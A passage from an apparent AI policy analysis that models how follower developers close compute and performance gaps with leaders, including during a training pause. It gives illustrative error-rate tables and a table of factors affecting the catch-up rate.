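Improvements that don't help a follower overtake a leader that is still training can let it catch up with one that has paused. The paused leader may keep some of its advantage, because it can collect new methods during the pause and apply them all when training resumes.

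### Followers with a constant budget

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, study what happens if followers never increase their spending but leaders spend more every year. Even on a constant budget, a follower's effective compute grows, because chips become cheaper and methods improve. After t years it is

follower: C₀ × (g_a × g_h)^t

leader: C₀ × (g_i × g_a × g_h)^t

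where C₀ is the starting amount, g_a is the yearly improvement in methods and data, g_h is the improvement in computation per dollar, and g_i is the growth of the leader's investment.

The leader's advantage in effective compute keeps growing, but its advantage in performance may not. A test score can't exceed 100%, so both developers eventually get close to the maximum. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the performance gap always closes on a measure with a maximum. On measures without one, it generally closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

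As an illustration, we assume that both start with an error rate of 40%. Each year, methods improve threefold, a dollar buys 49% more computation, and the leader's spending grows by a factor of 3.5. We also assume that halving the error takes 90 times as much effective compute, a figure that Fogelson and colleagues derive from the Chinchilla results.

| Years | Follower's error rate | Leader's error rate | Gap in points | Follower's errors per leader's error |
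|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 25% | 17% | 8 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 16% | 7% | 9 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 6% | 1% | 5 | 4.7 |
| 16 | 1% | 0.05% | 1 | 22 |

The gap in points first widens and then closes, while the ratio of errors grows without limit. After 16 years, the difference may hardly matter to someone who checks every answer, but it will matter a great deal to someone who wants a model to complete thousands of steps without a mistake. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess, where a cheap phone can now beat the world champion. A stronger engine adds nothing for that purpose, though engines can still improve against one another.

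The model assumes that followers share in improvements to methods. If leaders keep theirs secret, convergence takes longer. It still happens on measures with a ceiling, as long as some progress reaches followers. Convergence may also come too late to matter for policy, since the gap can widen for years first.

A pause largely removes the difference between measures with a ceiling and measures without one, because the leader's performance stops rising and the follower only has to reach a fixed level. With r = 3 and a constant budget that buys 49% more computation each year, a follower closes a tenfold gap in 18 months. An agreement that capped the number of operations would remove the benefit of cheaper chips and lengthen the wait back to 25 months.

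### What would raise or lower the catch-up rate

Lowering r changes the wait more than raising it by the same amount. For a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and no growth, lowering r from 3 to 2 adds 15 months to the wait, while raising it from 3 to 4 saves only 5. Restrictions that slow research even moderately could therefore lengthen the wait a lot. The table separates what researchers have measured from what they infer about a pause.

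| Factor | Likely effect during a pause | Measured | Argued |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stronger teacher | Lowers r near the paused level | Students often score below their teachers | How much this would slow followers |
| Closed access to leaders' models | Lowers r | Rough savings from distillation, which vary widely by test | How well leaders could enforce it |
| Less published research | Lowers r | – | The whole effect |
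| Too little compute for experiments | Lowers r | The gap in spending | Its effect on discoveries |
| Methods that need large scale | Lowers r if followers can't test them | Growing gains in models of up to 29 million parameters | Gains at frontier scale and from newer methods |
| Research restrictions | Lower r | – | The whole effect |
| Existing models as teachers | Keep r from falling as far | Savings at and around GPT-4's level | Savings near a paused frontier |
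| Knowing what is possible | Raises r up to the paused level | R1's release four months after o1 | The tenfold saving, since o1's compute is a guess |
| Research that needs little compute | Limits how far a cap lowers r | Published experiments for 36 innovations | Whether future innovations will be as cheap |
| AI systems doing research | Raises r if followers have access | Faster overall progress at Anthropic | The gain for followers |
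| Cheaper chips | Shorten the wait without changing r | 49% more computation per dollar each year | Whether followers could buy the chips |
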